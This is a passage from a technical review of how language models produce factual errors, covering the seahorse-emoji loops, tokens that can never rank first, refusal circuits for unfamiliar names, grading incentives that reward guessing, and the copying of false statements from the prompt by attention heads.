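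The loop can also end in the right answer, as it did for Kimi K2 after four wrong emoji. The failed attempts may have made "there is no seahorse emoji" a more likely continuation. But stating the truth does not always end the loop. The longest reply on the Artificial Analysis page states at one point that the real seahorse emoji doesn't exist and offers a crab instead, then continues with more attempts.

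Spicker treats the failure as a gap in the vocabulary, arguing that the model's knowledge of the world is correct but it has no token for what it represents. This describes the printing step reasonably well, but two parts of the argument are doubtful. First, a byte-level tokenizer can spell any Unicode character from smaller pieces, including an emoji with no token of its own. It can't spell a seahorse emoji because Unicode has not assigned one a number, and therefore a sequence of bytes. Second, the model's knowledge is not correct if its output states that the emoji exists.

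The distinction affects the remedy. A model that finds the Unicode list can answer "No" without having to print a seahorse, although Spicker argues that looking up facts would not help unless the system could also look up its own vocabulary. In *ChatGPT turns off when asked for seahorse emoji*, the German technology site heise found that Gemini and Meta AI answered correctly while GPT-5 went into a loop. Gemini and Meta AI also had information about Vogel's post, so they had probably drawn on recent web pages.

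### Answers from 2026

Newer models mostly avoid the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. In Opper's poll *is there a seahorse emoji?*, from about March 2026, GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Grok 4.1 Fast and Sonar Pro all answered no, and Sonar Pro cited Emojipedia. Only Kimi K2.5 answered yes, and it gave the bison emoji's Unicode number. All five models in a second Opper poll, *AI Roundtable Debate*, answered no.

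Each poll recorded one answer per model and offered "No" as an option. The polls test whether a model claims that the emoji exists, but they give little evidence of what it would print if a user insisted on seeing one. By then there were also many articles online about this question, so newer models may have learned the answer for seahorses without becoming more reliable about other missing characters.

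### Tokens that can never rank first

A token that does exist can also be impossible to choose as the likeliest one, whatever the prompt, if its output embedding lies between those of other tokens. The simplest case has one dimension and three tokens, with output embeddings at 0, 1 and 2. The final state is then a single number h, and the three logits are

0, h and 2h

The token at 2 has the highest logit when h is positive, the token at 0 has the highest when h is negative, and all three tie when h is zero, so the token at 1 can never score strictly highest. With h = 1, the tokens at 0, 1 and 2 have probabilities of about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67. The middle token's probability is highest when h is zero, where it reaches one third. A program that draws tokens at random can therefore still print it, but one that always takes the most likely token will not, except perhaps in a tie.

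The same holds in any number of dimensions. Suppose that the output embedding of token c is a weighted average of other tokens' embeddings,

u_c = Σᵢ λᵢ uᵢ

where the weights λᵢ are not negative and add up to 1. Taking the inner product of both sides with the final state h gives

z_c = Σᵢ λᵢ zᵢ ≤ the largest zᵢ

If the vector of token c is a weighted average of other tokens' vectors, its logit is the same weighted average of their logits, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. The set of all such averages is called the convex hull of the vectors. In two dimensions, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Only tokens at the corners of the hull can rank first.

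In *Stolen Probability*, Demeter and colleagues (2020) named this the stolen probability effect, because the surrounding tokens take probability from the enclosed one in every context. In their example, if "America" lay inside the hull, a model could not give it a high probability after "the United States of", however predictable the word was. To measure the effect, they compared neural models with n-gram models, which predict words from counts of short sequences and don't have this limit.

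*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (2022), by Grivas and colleagues, later found that tokens a model can never rank first are possible but rare. They can occur in small recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, but seldom do in modern transformers.

*Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) also tested whether some words can never rank first. It studied language models that look up similar passages in a store of text as well as making their own predictions. The lookup can put any word first if a stored passage is close enough, and the researchers suspected that this was why it improved predictions. They ran Grivas and colleagues' code on the output embeddings of two such models and found that every word could already rank first without the lookup, so the improvement in those models must have another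 cause.

The number of dimensions helps explain why the problem is rare. Suppose the middle token in the example is slightly off the line, so that the three embeddings are (0, 0), (1, 0.1) and (2, 0). For the state (0, 10), the logits are 0, 1 and 0, so the middle token has the highest logit. A token is completely blocked only if other embeddings surround it in every direction. In the 1,600 dimensions of GPT-2 XL, that generally takes at least 1,601 of them. The vocabulary of 50,257 tokens is large enough for this, but a trained embedding avoids being blocked if it extends beyond the others in just one direction.

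Tokens near the average of all the embeddings are the most likely exceptions, because that average is always inside the hull. Some glitch tokens lie near it in GPT-2's shared embedding matrix, so the limit could make them even harder to print.

A single prompt can rule out this limit as the cause of an ordinary factual error. If a model ranks "Dallas" strictly first after even one prompt, the output embedding of "Dallas" is not inside the hull. The model's failure to name Dallas as Darrell Nulisch's home must then come from the state that reached the output layer for that question, together with the advantage that some tokens have over others.

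## Invented people: why the model answers instead of saying it does not know

No well-known athlete is named Michael Batkin. When a user asked Claude 3.5 Haiku which sport Batkin plays, the model replied that it could find no record of such a sports figure. But when it was given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball".

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) used the name Batkin to investigate what makes a model decline to answer. The same Anthropic study also traced how Claude names Austin as the capital of the state containing Dallas. In ordinary text, a sentence like the one about Batkin nearly always goes on to name a sport, so a guess is a reasonable prediction. Fine-tuning trained the model to respond differently when the text is laid out as a conversation between a user and an assistant.

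### A refusal that familiar names switch off

In the conversation about Batkin, features related to sport raised the scores of various sports, but a second group, which the researchers labelled "can't answer", raised the score of an apology more. Features that respond to almost any conversation with a user activate this second group, so the model is inclined to decline by default. "Unknown name" features add to the effect. The name's tokens and a general first-name feature activate them, which suggests that they too are on by default whenever a name appears.

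A familiar name turns off the refusal. When the question was about Michael Jordan, features specific to him activated "known entity" and "known answer" features, which suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "Basketball".

The researchers tested this account by changing the features' activity in Claude. Boosting the "known answer" features in the Batkin prompt made the model name a seemingly random sport, in one case chess. Suppressing them in the Jordan prompt sometimes produced words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified". But activating the "unknown name" features was not enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the changes also had to be large compared with the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

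The same features helped to explain an error that occurred without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper that he did not write. It answered that it could not confidently name a paper by Josh Batson, one of the study's authors.

Several "known answer" and "known entity" features were active for Karpathy, though less than for Jordan. Suppressing them strongly enough made the model decline to answer. For Batson, boosting the "known answer" features made it invent an answer. Recognising a name can apparently switch off the refusal even when the model cannot supply the particular fact. This explains why the model answered about Karpathy, but not why it chose that paper. The choice may involve the same drift towards famous items as the answer "Musk" for Elon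 Ganor.

Lindsey and colleagues assume that the model had not learned about any paper by Karpathy. If it could have named one when asked a different question, the error would also involve failed recall. They chose these examples because their method worked on them, and they estimate that it gives satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they try. Their substitute network takes Claude's attention patterns as given, so they cannot use it to explain why a head attends to one word rather than another.

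### Directions for known and unknown names

Evidence about attention comes from open-weight models. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, studied two sizes of Google's Gemma 2 and, more briefly, Llama 3.1 8B. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that approximate a hidden state as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary:

x ≈ b + Σⱼ aⱼ dⱼ

Here dⱼ is a direction, aⱼ is its strength (zero for most directions) and b is a constant vector.

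They collected basketball players, films, songs and cities from Wikidata. An entity counted as known if the model gave at least two of its attributes correctly, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They dropped the cases in between. For each direction, they then calculated a separation score at the last token of the name:

s = share of unknown names that activate it − share of known names that activate it

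They selected the direction with the highest minimum score across the four kinds of entity, and used the reverse difference to find a direction for known names. The best directions were in the middle layers. The one for unknown names responded to "Michael Joordan", the film "20 Angry Men" and a Beatles song called "Turquoise Submarine". Each of these consists mostly of ordinary words, so the input embeddings of the separate tokens can hardly show that the combination is unfamiliar, and the model's layers have to compute this.

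To test the effect on refusals, the researchers asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. Adding the "unknown" direction to the hidden states made the model decline nearly all of them. Altering the weights so that no layer could add this direction to the hidden states greatly reduced refusals. Adding the "known" direction had a slight effect overall, although it made the model invent an answer about a made-up player, Wilson Brown. The effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama.

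The autoencoders were trained on the base model, but their directions also affected refusals in the chat model. Google's report on Gemma 2 mentions fine-tuning data that encourage refusals. Fine-tuning therefore seems to have taught the model to refuse based on a distinction the base model already represented.

The directions also changed attention. In Gemma 2 2B, two heads that extract attributes attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the "unknown" direction at the last token of a known name reduced this attention, and adding the "known" direction increased it. This partly answers a question that Yuksekgonul and colleagues left open, by showing that the state at a name can cause the weak attention that often accompanies a wrong answer.

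The answer "pickleball" could arise in the same way. If the name contributes little information, the words "plays the sport of" still raise the scores of all sports, and one of them has to score highest. This is an inference from the two studies, neither of which traced the attention heads in the Batkin prompt.

Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge that their labels are imperfect. A model may guess two attributes of an entity it knows nothing about, or fail to recall the attributes of one it does know. The "unknown" direction may therefore partly reflect failed recall rather than missing information.

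The researchers also looked for a signal of uncertainty in the chat models when they did answer a question. In an earlier 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, one direction predicted wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.73. In ordinary text, the same direction is active on statements that a cause is unknown or that someone's condition was not disclosed. The model's activations therefore contained some indication that its answer might be wrong, but the model answered anyway.

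### Models that never decline

A model that recognises a name as unfamiliar will not decline to answer unless something links that recognition to declining. Brzezinka (2026), in *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, asked models from four families about real and invented Polish people and places. A probe on the model's internal state at the end of the question, before any answer, estimated whether the name was real. The table shows the probe's AUROC for the largest model in each family and how often that model declined to answer.

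| Model | Probe's AUROC, real against invented | Declined, real names | Declined, invented names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bielik 11B | 0.93 | 0% | 0% |
| PLLuM 12B | 0.90 | 0% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.87 | 44% | 62% |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.86 | 0% | 0% |

All four models carried information about whether a name was real, but only Gemma declined to answer. Some of this information may come from the name's spelling, because a classifier given only the spelling reached 0.79. Familiarity alone does not explain Gemma's refusals, since it declined 52 to 64% of the time for real people, depending on their profession, but only 3% for real cities.

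Moving Gemma's hidden states along a single familiarity direction almost completely controlled whether it refused. Moving them towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Moving them towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Moves of the same size in random directions produced broken text but no refusals. Brzezinka tested only 42 athletes per group, computed the direction from the same athletes, and applied the change throughout the answer. The experiment shows that the direction can control refusals, but not that Gemma normally relies on it.

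Other tests find large differences between models. *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) divides the models it tested on people's names into those that often decline to answer and those that always produce a confident biography. In *Comparative assessment of large language models for microbial phenotype assignment*, 57 models had to classify invented species of microbe and could answer "NA" for unknown ones. They made up a classification in 33.6% of cases overall, ranging from 0.5% for GPT-5 nano to 92% for Llama 3.2 3B. GPT-5 nano did slightly better than the larger GPT-5, so size alone does not explain the differences.

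### The margin between answering and declining

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, measured how close models come to declining. Their measure resembles the selection margin, but it compares answering with abstaining:

Δ = z_c − z_a

Here z_a is the highest logit among 17 tokens that often begin an admission of ignorance, such as "Unfortunately", "Unknown" and "I", and z_c is the highest logit among all other tokens. The model leans towards an answer if the margin Δ is zero or positive. For one unanswerable question, Qwen3.5 4B had a margin of 3.25, which made the top answering token about 26 times as likely as the top abstaining one. The sign of the margin matched the full reply in 97.6% of cases.

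The margin depends only on the likeliest token on each side. Suppose, with invented numbers, that "I", the start of an apology, has a probability of 0.3 and seven sports have 0.1 each. The margin is negative, and a program that always takes the likeliest token begins an apology. A program that samples tokens according to their probabilities names a sport 70% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues always took the likeliest token.

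The researchers tested ten instruction-tuned models with 3 to 14 billion parameters on 1,000 questions from each of three benchmarks. In the first benchmark, the unanswerable questions are about things nobody knows, such as future events and unsolved problems. In the second, they come with a passage that does not contain the answer. In the third, they take several steps to answer, and one of the documents needed is missing.

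The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.81, but the models still leaned towards an answer on 27% of the unanswerable questions. This share ranged from 11% in Qwen3.5 9B to 41% in Gemma 3 4B.

To find the components responsible, the researchers split the margin into contributions from individual attention heads and MLP layers, as in direct logit attribution. They gave each component a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies its output. They kept the model's weights fixed and adjusted the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones.

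They then repeated the adjustment twice, once with a pressure pushing all gates open and once with a pressure pushing them closed. They classed a component as commitment-promoting if its gate stayed open despite the closing pressure, and as abstention-promoting if its gate stayed closed despite the opening pressure. Components whose gates followed the pressure mattered little. Together, the two groups made up a median of 5.2% of a model's components, and about a quarter of those were MLP layers.

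Components that promote commitment tended to come earlier. The margin also grew through the first 80% of the layers, whether or not the model eventually declined. It then fell sharply when the model correctly declined, but when the model wrongly answered, the margin kept rising until about 90% of the way through and fell too late. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that abstention signals are present but often too weak to overturn the commitment built up in earlier layers.

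Amplifying the components gave some support to this account. On the test questions, multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting components by up to three reduced answers to unanswerable questions from 30% to 20%, but increased unnecessary refusals from 32% to 42%. Even multiplying the output by 1,000 did not eliminate answers to unanswerable questions. Strongly amplifying the commitment-promoting components nearly eliminated unnecessary refusals.

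Removing the commitment-promoting components switched 31.7% of decisions from declining to answering and only 3.4% the other way, although it should have made the models decline more often. It helps to explain this result that the gates identify components that add more to the margin on answerable questions than on unanswerable ones, and such a component may push towards a refusal when a question is unanswerable. Removing these components also made the margin a much worse indicator of whether a question was answerable. They evidently do more than push the model to answer, so the account of early commitment and late correction is too simple.

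The researchers also trained a small classifier on the separate contributions of these components. It correctly classified whether to answer in 81% of cases, compared with 69% for the sign of the margin, and reduced unnecessary refusals from 32% to 13%. If the test set was evenly split between answerable and unanswerable questions, as the figures suggest, the share of unanswerable questions that got an answer fell only from about 30% to 25%. Most of the improvement came from answering more of the answerable ones.

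None of the three benchmarks tests the typical factual error, in which the question has an answer but the model does not give it. Nguyen and colleagues explicitly exclude wrong answers to answerable questions, such as "Chicago" as Darrell Nulisch's home.

### Why training favours a guess

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, explain guessing without examining any layers. Their argument applies to any model that learns the distribution of its training text, whether or not it is a transformer. They begin with the observation that a model that generates text can also serve as a classifier, by accepting a statement as valid if its probability exceeds a threshold. If the training text contains no errors, they prove that

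error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate − |V|/|E| − δ

Here |V| and |E| are the numbers of plausible valid statements and plausible false statements, and the classifier's threshold is 1/|E|. The misclassification rate applies to an equal mix of valid statements and random errors. The term δ measures miscalibration as the difference between the total probability the model gives to the statements above the threshold and their actual frequency. If someone's birthday never appears in the training text, nothing distinguishes the right date from the 364 wrong ones. The classifier must then make mistakes, and so must a well-calibrated generator.

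For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the error rate depends on how many facts the training text contains only once. Their share is a good estimate of how often the model will face a fact it has never seen, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training examples and s is the share of them whose question appears with an answer exactly once. If s is 20%, N is 100 million and calibration is perfect, the model must get at least 18% of birthdays wrong. With only a million examples, the guaranteed minimum is about 8%.

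A model could avoid these errors by always replying "I don't know", but its replies would no longer match the training text, and δ would be large. Basic training tends to keep δ small, because a model that could improve its predictions by rescaling their probabilities would learn to do so. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard such errors as inevitable only for base models. Later training can teach a model to decline, but it makes the model less well calibrated.

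The theorem assumes that every question has a correct answer, so it does not strictly cover an invented person like Michael Batkin. The reasoning still fits the model's answer, "Pickleball", because a model that imitates ordinary text has to complete the sentence with some sport.

To explain why guessing survives later training, the researchers point to how developers grade models. If a correct answer earns one point and both errors and refusals earn nothing, guessing always has the higher expected score. Even a random birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average. If an error costs L points, a guess with probability p of being right pays only when

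p − L(1 − p) > 0, or p > L/(1 + L)

If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer loses 3 and declining to answer scores 0, the model should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. "Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten influential benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for declining.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, tested how such grading affects a simple safeguard. Four models each answered 4,326 factual questions twice, and a model declined to answer a question if it judged its two answers inconsistent. The table gives the shares of right and wrong answers, with the wrong shares calculated from the published scores.

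| Model | Right / wrong, ordinary answers | Right / wrong, with the consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% / 28% | 61% / 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% / 44% | 42% / 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% / 47% | 36% / 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% / 30% | 34% / 20% |

The check removed many errors but lowered accuracy in every model, so a developer who looked only at accuracy would reject it. When the question stated how errors and refusals would be scored, and the check followed the same rule, the check improved the scores of all four models.

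Stating the rule also changed the models' behaviour without the check. With a one-point penalty for each error, GPT-5's average score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 when the prompt explained the scoring. But with penalties of 3 or 9 points, all four models scored below zero, so they would have done better by declining every question.

The experiment shows that accuracy scores discourage a useful safeguard, but not how much of the models' guessing comes from such scores. Training the same model under two grading rules would test this more directly.

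### A poor signal or a low threshold

The circuit and training explanations are mostly compatible. To decline unfamiliar questions, a model needs a signal of whether it can answer and a threshold below which it declines. The studies of Claude and Gemma describe possible signals and how they affect the reply. The argument about grading explains why training might set the threshold too low. The models that never declined in Brzezinka's tests fit this account, because their internal states distinguished real names from invented ones but their replies did not reflect the difference.

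Raising the threshold for answering cannot correct a poor familiarity signal. When Nguyen and colleagues strengthened the abstention-promoting components, the models declined more unanswerable questions but also more answerable ones. If the signal is the main weakness, penalising errors in training would also make models decline more answerable questions, unless it improved the signal. The same penalty should remove many false answers with few unnecessary refusals if the main weakness is the threshold.

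The explanations differ more over what the model lacks. Nguyen and colleagues describe unsupported answers as a failure of control rather than of knowledge. When a birthday never appeared in training, however, the model both lacks the correct date and fails to decline to answer. Better control would make the model say "I don't know" instead of giving a false date, but it could not supply the correct one.

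Karpathy's paper is a different case because rarity alone probably does not explain the error. Kalai and colleagues point out that models often invent references even though publications tend to appear many times, on personal pages, in reference lists and in announcements. They suggest that the model may represent such facts poorly even when the training text repeats them. The statistical argument does not identify the fault in the network. One partial explanation is that the features that responded to Karpathy's name suppressed the refusal without supplying a paper he had written.

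## A false statement in the prompt: what attention copies and what it ignores

In the errors described so far, the model answers from its weights, but a false answer can also come from the prompt. Given "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the smallest version of GPT-2 usually continues with "Google", although it completes the second sentence with "Apple" when that sentence stands alone.

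Only attention can carry "Google" from the first sentence to the end of the second, so it is an obvious possible cause of the error. But a model also needs to copy from the prompt to use a document, a correction or its own written reasoning.

### How a transformer copies

Some attention heads specialise in continuing repeated sequences. If token A was followed by token B earlier in the text and A appears again, these heads raise the logit of B. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, call them induction heads.

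The process takes two heads in different layers. At B's position, the first head attends to the previous token, A, and records in B's residual stream that A came before it. When A appears again, the second head, called the induction head, forms a query that matches this information, so it attends to B and copies it. Beckmann and Queloz describe the query as a search for a token marked as coming after one like the current token.

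In the iPhone prompt, the first head adds information at "Google" that the previous token was "by". The induction head at the final "by" uses this information to attend to "Google" and raise its logit, whether or not Google developed the iPhone.

Olsson and colleagues identify induction heads by testing attention heads on repeated sequences of random tokens. To qualify, a head must attend to the token that followed the current token's earlier occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit. The model cannot have memorised random sequences, so a head that passes is applying a general rule.

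Removing induction heads from small models greatly reduces the models' ability to use earlier text, which is causal evidence that these heads matter. In large models, the evidence is mainly correlational. Induction heads form early in training, just as the models become much better at predicting tokens late in a passage.

Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, found a second kind of induction head in large models, which copies whole words instead of single tokens. When they disabled the token-level heads, models paraphrased text they would otherwise have repeated verbatim. A false statement could therefore influence an answer even if the model doesn't repeat its exact wording.

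### "Google" against "Apple"

*Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) used 10,000 prompts like the one about the iPhone to study how a copied word competes with a recalled fact. GPT-2 small, with 117 million parameters, gave the false word in 96% of cases. Pythia 6.9B gave the true one in about 30% of cases.

To find which heads were responsible, they used direct logit attribution to compare how much each head added to the logits of "Google" and "Apple" at the final position.

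In GPT-2, heads 6 and 9 in layer 9 and heads 0 and 10 in layer 10 strongly favoured the false word. Head 7 in layer 10 and head 10 in layer 11 favoured the true one, and these two accounted for about 70% of the total effect against the false word. Attention contributed more than the MLP layers to the competition between the two words.

All six heads attended mainly to the false word. The two opposing heads lowered the logit of "Google" by about 1.1 each instead of raising that of "Apple". A map of attention weights would therefore not show which heads copy the false statement and which counteract it.

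Ortu and colleagues then multiplied the attention weight on the false word by 5 in the two opposing heads, which raised GPT-2's share of true answers from 4% to about 50%. Changing three heads in Pythia raised its share from 30% to about 50%. Disabling the two heads in GPT-2 lowered its share from 4.13% to 0.65%.

Pythia also gave the true answer more often when the two candidate words were similar, reaching nearly 45% of cases for the most similar pairs, as measured by word2vec. This is not what one might expect if similar embeddings caused factual errors. One possible reason is that copying "Google" also raises the logits of words with similar output embeddings, including "Apple".

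Because the prompt begins with "Redefine", Ortu and colleagues treat "Google" as the response that follows the prompt and "Apple" as a failure to do so. These percentages are therefore not error rates. The experiment shows which source of information determines the model's answer, but it doesn't test which one a user would prefer.

### What later tests confirmed and disputed

In *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025) reproduced most of these results. They again increased the share of true answers by strengthening the same heads. When they moderately strengthened random heads in the same layers instead, GPT-2 still mostly repeated the false word.

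Ortu and colleagues had interpreted the opposing heads as supporting facts by suppressing the false alternative. Campregher and colleagues disagreed. They replaced the false statement in the prompt with a true one, giving "iPhone was developed by Apple. iPhone was developed by". If the heads suppressed only falsehoods, strengthening them should have done no harm. Instead, GPT-2's share of correct answers fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention weights by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied them by 10. Pythia's share also fell below 70% at the higher setting, and most of its incorrect answers were words like "the" and "also".

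The heads evidently suppress copying whether the copied word is true or false. *Copy Suppression* (2023) had already described the same two GPT-2 heads this way. It also found that if one head doesn't suppress a token, the token remains a likely prediction, which triggers the other head to suppress it.

Much of what looked like recall in GPT-2 may also have been copying. In 62% of its prompts, the subject's name contained the answer, as "Honda Aviator" contains "Honda". With the attention weights multiplied by 10, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the rest. For 45% of the rest, it gave neither the true word nor the false one. Pythia relied less on having the answer in the name. On prompts without this hint, the intervention raised its share of true answers from about 30% to 40%.

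A second reproduction, *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"* (Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues, 2025), found further problems with the prompts. GPT-2 gave the true word as its top prediction for only 5,179 of the 10,000 original statements, even without a false statement before them. The main results for GPT-2 and Pythia still held on the corrected dataset. In the newer Llama 3.1 8B, however, changing the most influential attention heads raised the share of true answers only from 15% to 22%.

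When Dotsinski and colleagues replaced the repeated sentence with a question, such as "What company developed iPhone?", GPT-2 gave the true answer in 49.8% of cases, compared with 5.0% in the original format. The two sets of prompts were not identical, but the difference is about as large as the effect of changing the heads. Campregher and colleagues also found more true answers when the false statement and the unfinished sentence had different structures. Induction heads respond to repetition, so the original prompts made copying unusually likely.

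Which heads are involved also depends on the subject. One head in Pythia favoured the false word in prompts about locations and the true word in prompts about languages. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites similar evidence that heads can switch roles when the conflict between prompt and memory changes slightly. Strengthening a fixed set of heads is therefore unlikely to counteract every kind of false statement in a prompt.

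### Replacing attention with another mechanism

A more direct way to test whether attention causes these errors is to compare transformers with models that have no attention. In the first of their two experiments, Sadi and colleagues compared five pairs of models with 130 million to 2.8 billion parameters, each consisting of a Pythia transformer and a Mamba model. Both families were trained on the same text and used the same tokenizer.

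Mamba is a state-space model. Instead of looking back at earlier positions, each layer keeps a state of fixed size and updates it at every token. In simplified form,

h(t) = A(t) h(t−1) + B(t) x(t)

where x(t) is the current input, A(t) controls how much of the old state remains, and B(t) controls what the layer adds. A transformer can attend directly to a word 300 tokens back. Mamba can use that word only if its state still contains the information.

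Sadi and colleagues first asked the two largest models 200 difficult questions from SimpleQA without any supporting text. Each model answered 3 correctly, and both made factual errors on the same 182 questions.

They then wrote short texts about 111 facts, including national capitals, currencies, chemical symbols and the writers of famous books. One line in each text was a plausible falsehood, such as "The capital of Australia is Sydney". The other lines were true but unrelated, such as "Cows produce milk". Each fact had six versions, with the false line first, in the middle or last in a text of 9 or 31 lines, making 666 items in all. Pythia 2.8B repeated the falsehood on 650 items and Mamba 2.8B on 566.

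The table gives the results for four of the pairs, with Pythia's figure first in each cell. It leaves out the smallest pair because those models often could not find the relevant line.

| Pythia / Mamba | Facts known without the text, of 111 | Falsehood repeated, of 666 | Falsehood repeated in 31-line texts, on facts both knew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410M / 370M | 41 / 54 | 646 / 427 | 80 / 28 of 87 |
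| 1B / 790M | 27 / 97 | 653 / 542 | 73 / 40 of 78 |
| 1.4B / 1.4B | 83 / 105 | 648 / 186 | 235 / 63 of 243 |
| 2.8B / 2.8B | 95 / 103 | 650 / 566 | 264 / 210 of 279 |

The last column includes only facts that both models in a pair had answered correctly without a text. Pythia still repeated the falsehood more often in every pair, so the difference is not simply due to Mamba getting more facts right to begin with.

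Mamba might also have failed to read the line. To check, Sadi and colleagues put true statements in the texts and tested facts that the model could not recall beforehand. In 31-line texts, Mamba 2.8B found the answer for 7 of 8 such facts, and Mamba 790M for all 14. The smaller Mamba 370M found 43 of 57, compared with 68 of 70 for the Pythia model paired with it, so weaker reading probably explains part of the gap in that pair.

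The control cannot rule out that a Mamba model reads a line less reliably when the line contradicts a stored fact. *Repeat After Me* (Jelassi, Brandfonbrener and colleagues, 2024) proves that a fixed-size state limits how much text a model can copy, and reports that trained transformers are much better than state-space models at retrieving information from a prompt. Consistent with this, Mamba 2.8B repeated the falsehood in 93.7% of the 9-line texts but 76.3% of the 31-line ones. A model that could no longer retrieve the false line would also give its stored answer.

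Weak reading probably isn't the whole explanation, because the kind of fact mattered too. In the longer texts, the four Mamba models accepted 67% of false capitals but only 35% of false authors. *Pride and Prejudice* and Austen appear together so often that the stored link may be especially hard to override. Pythia also accepted false authors least often, though its rate was still 83%.

### How much blame attention deserves

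In these experiments, transformers repeated a falsehood from the prompt in their answers more reliably than state-space models did. Attention may not be the only reason, because Pythia and Mamba also differ in other parts of their layers and in their training settings. The two largest Mamba models differed more from each other (186 and 566 items) than the larger one did from Pythia, so attention alone cannot explain all the variation.

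Models without attention can also copy. *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models* (2025) found that Mamba performs induction too, but through short convolutions, which combine information from neighbouring tokens, rather than through its state-space component.

The equal scores on SimpleQA are weak evidence that the choice of mechanism has no effect on recall without a text. Each model answered only 3 of 200 questions correctly, which left little room to do worse, so the test could have missed a real difference. On the easier questions about the 111 facts, Mamba recalled more than Pythia in every pair. This does not prove that attention harms recall, because Pythia 1B recalled fewer facts than the smaller Pythia 410M, which suggests that some models had trouble with the question format.

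The prompts also included an instruction to answer "using ONLY what the text says" and two worked examples that did so with invented facts. Answering "Sydney" rather than "Canberra" therefore meant following the instruction. The experiment does not show how often a transformer would adopt a false statement without being told to.

All of these models had at most 3 billion parameters and no training to follow instructions, so larger assistants may handle conflicting information differently. The behaviour is not unique to Pythia. Sadi and colleagues also tested four transformers from other families, which repeated the falsehood in at least 98.8% of the longer texts.

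### When the text should win

Users often want a model to rely on the prompt. A company's current price list should override older prices in the model's training text, and a question about a novel should get an answer that is true in the novel. Systems that search for documents before answering depend on the model using the text they retrieve. A model also relies on copying its own words when it writes "Dallas is in Texas" before naming the state's capital.

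*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that four of five models followed a single source in the prompt in about 94 to 100% of cases. A model that ignored such sources would not repeat their false statements, but it would also miss their corrections. Because copying does not distinguish false statements from corrections, Sadi and colleagues recommend filtering the documents that enter the prompt.

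Even irrelevant text can affect an answer. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* cites an earlier study of six models. In more than 60% of cases, an unrelated passage before a question made the models disregard an answer they had learned. For example, a passage about medieval poetry might come before a question about who directed *The Dark Knight*. The passage contains no false answer, so copying one cannot explain the effect.

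### Correct facts that go unused

The opposite error occurs when the prompt contains the right answer but the model gives a wrong one. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Why LLMs Hallucinate on Structured Knowledge* by testing the chat version of Llama 2 7B on 5,000 questions about films. Each prompt listed up to 20 facts from a database, including the answer, in a form such as "Conspiracy release_year 2001".

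They measured two things. The first was how much more attention the answer tokens paid to the core facts, the ones that link the question to the answer, than to the rest of the input. They averaged this difference over all heads and layers. The second was how well the model's state near the end of the network matched the supplied facts:

match = highest value of cos(h, gᵢ) over the supplied facts i

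Here h is the state for an answer token and gᵢ is the model's representation of fact i. The final score is the average of this value over the answer tokens.

Li and colleagues split the answers at the median of each measure. They repeated the analysis with questions that required two facts and with questions about tables. The table gives the share of wrong answers in each group.

| Attention to core facts | Match with supplied facts | One fact | Two facts | Tables |
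|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | 9.5% | 36.4% | 84.1% |
| Low | High | 5.0% | 14.8% | 80.9% |
| Low | Low | 22.2% | 18.4% | 87.5% |
| High | Low | 10.9% | 54.4% | 85.9% |

They conclude that errors arise when attention concentrates too narrowly on the core facts and when MLP layers fail to use the supplied information, so the model reverts to what it learned in training. They consider the MLP failure the more consistent sign of an error, because the lowest error rate always occurs in a group with a high match and the highest in a group with a low match.

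The figures only partly support this. For questions that needed one fact, errors were more common when the match was poor. But among answers with a poor match, errors were twice as common when attention to the core facts was low, the opposite of what we would expect if too narrow a focus caused them. For questions that needed two facts, attention distinguished right from wrong answers better than the match did. On tables, the model failed at least 80% of the time in every group.

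A poor match also doesn't show that the MLP layers failed, because Li and colleagues measured the state after nearly all the layers, when it already contained the outputs of both attention and MLPs. If attention never brought over the right fact, the match would be poor even if every MLP layer worked normally. Li and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis is observational and that interventions would be needed to clarify the mechanism.

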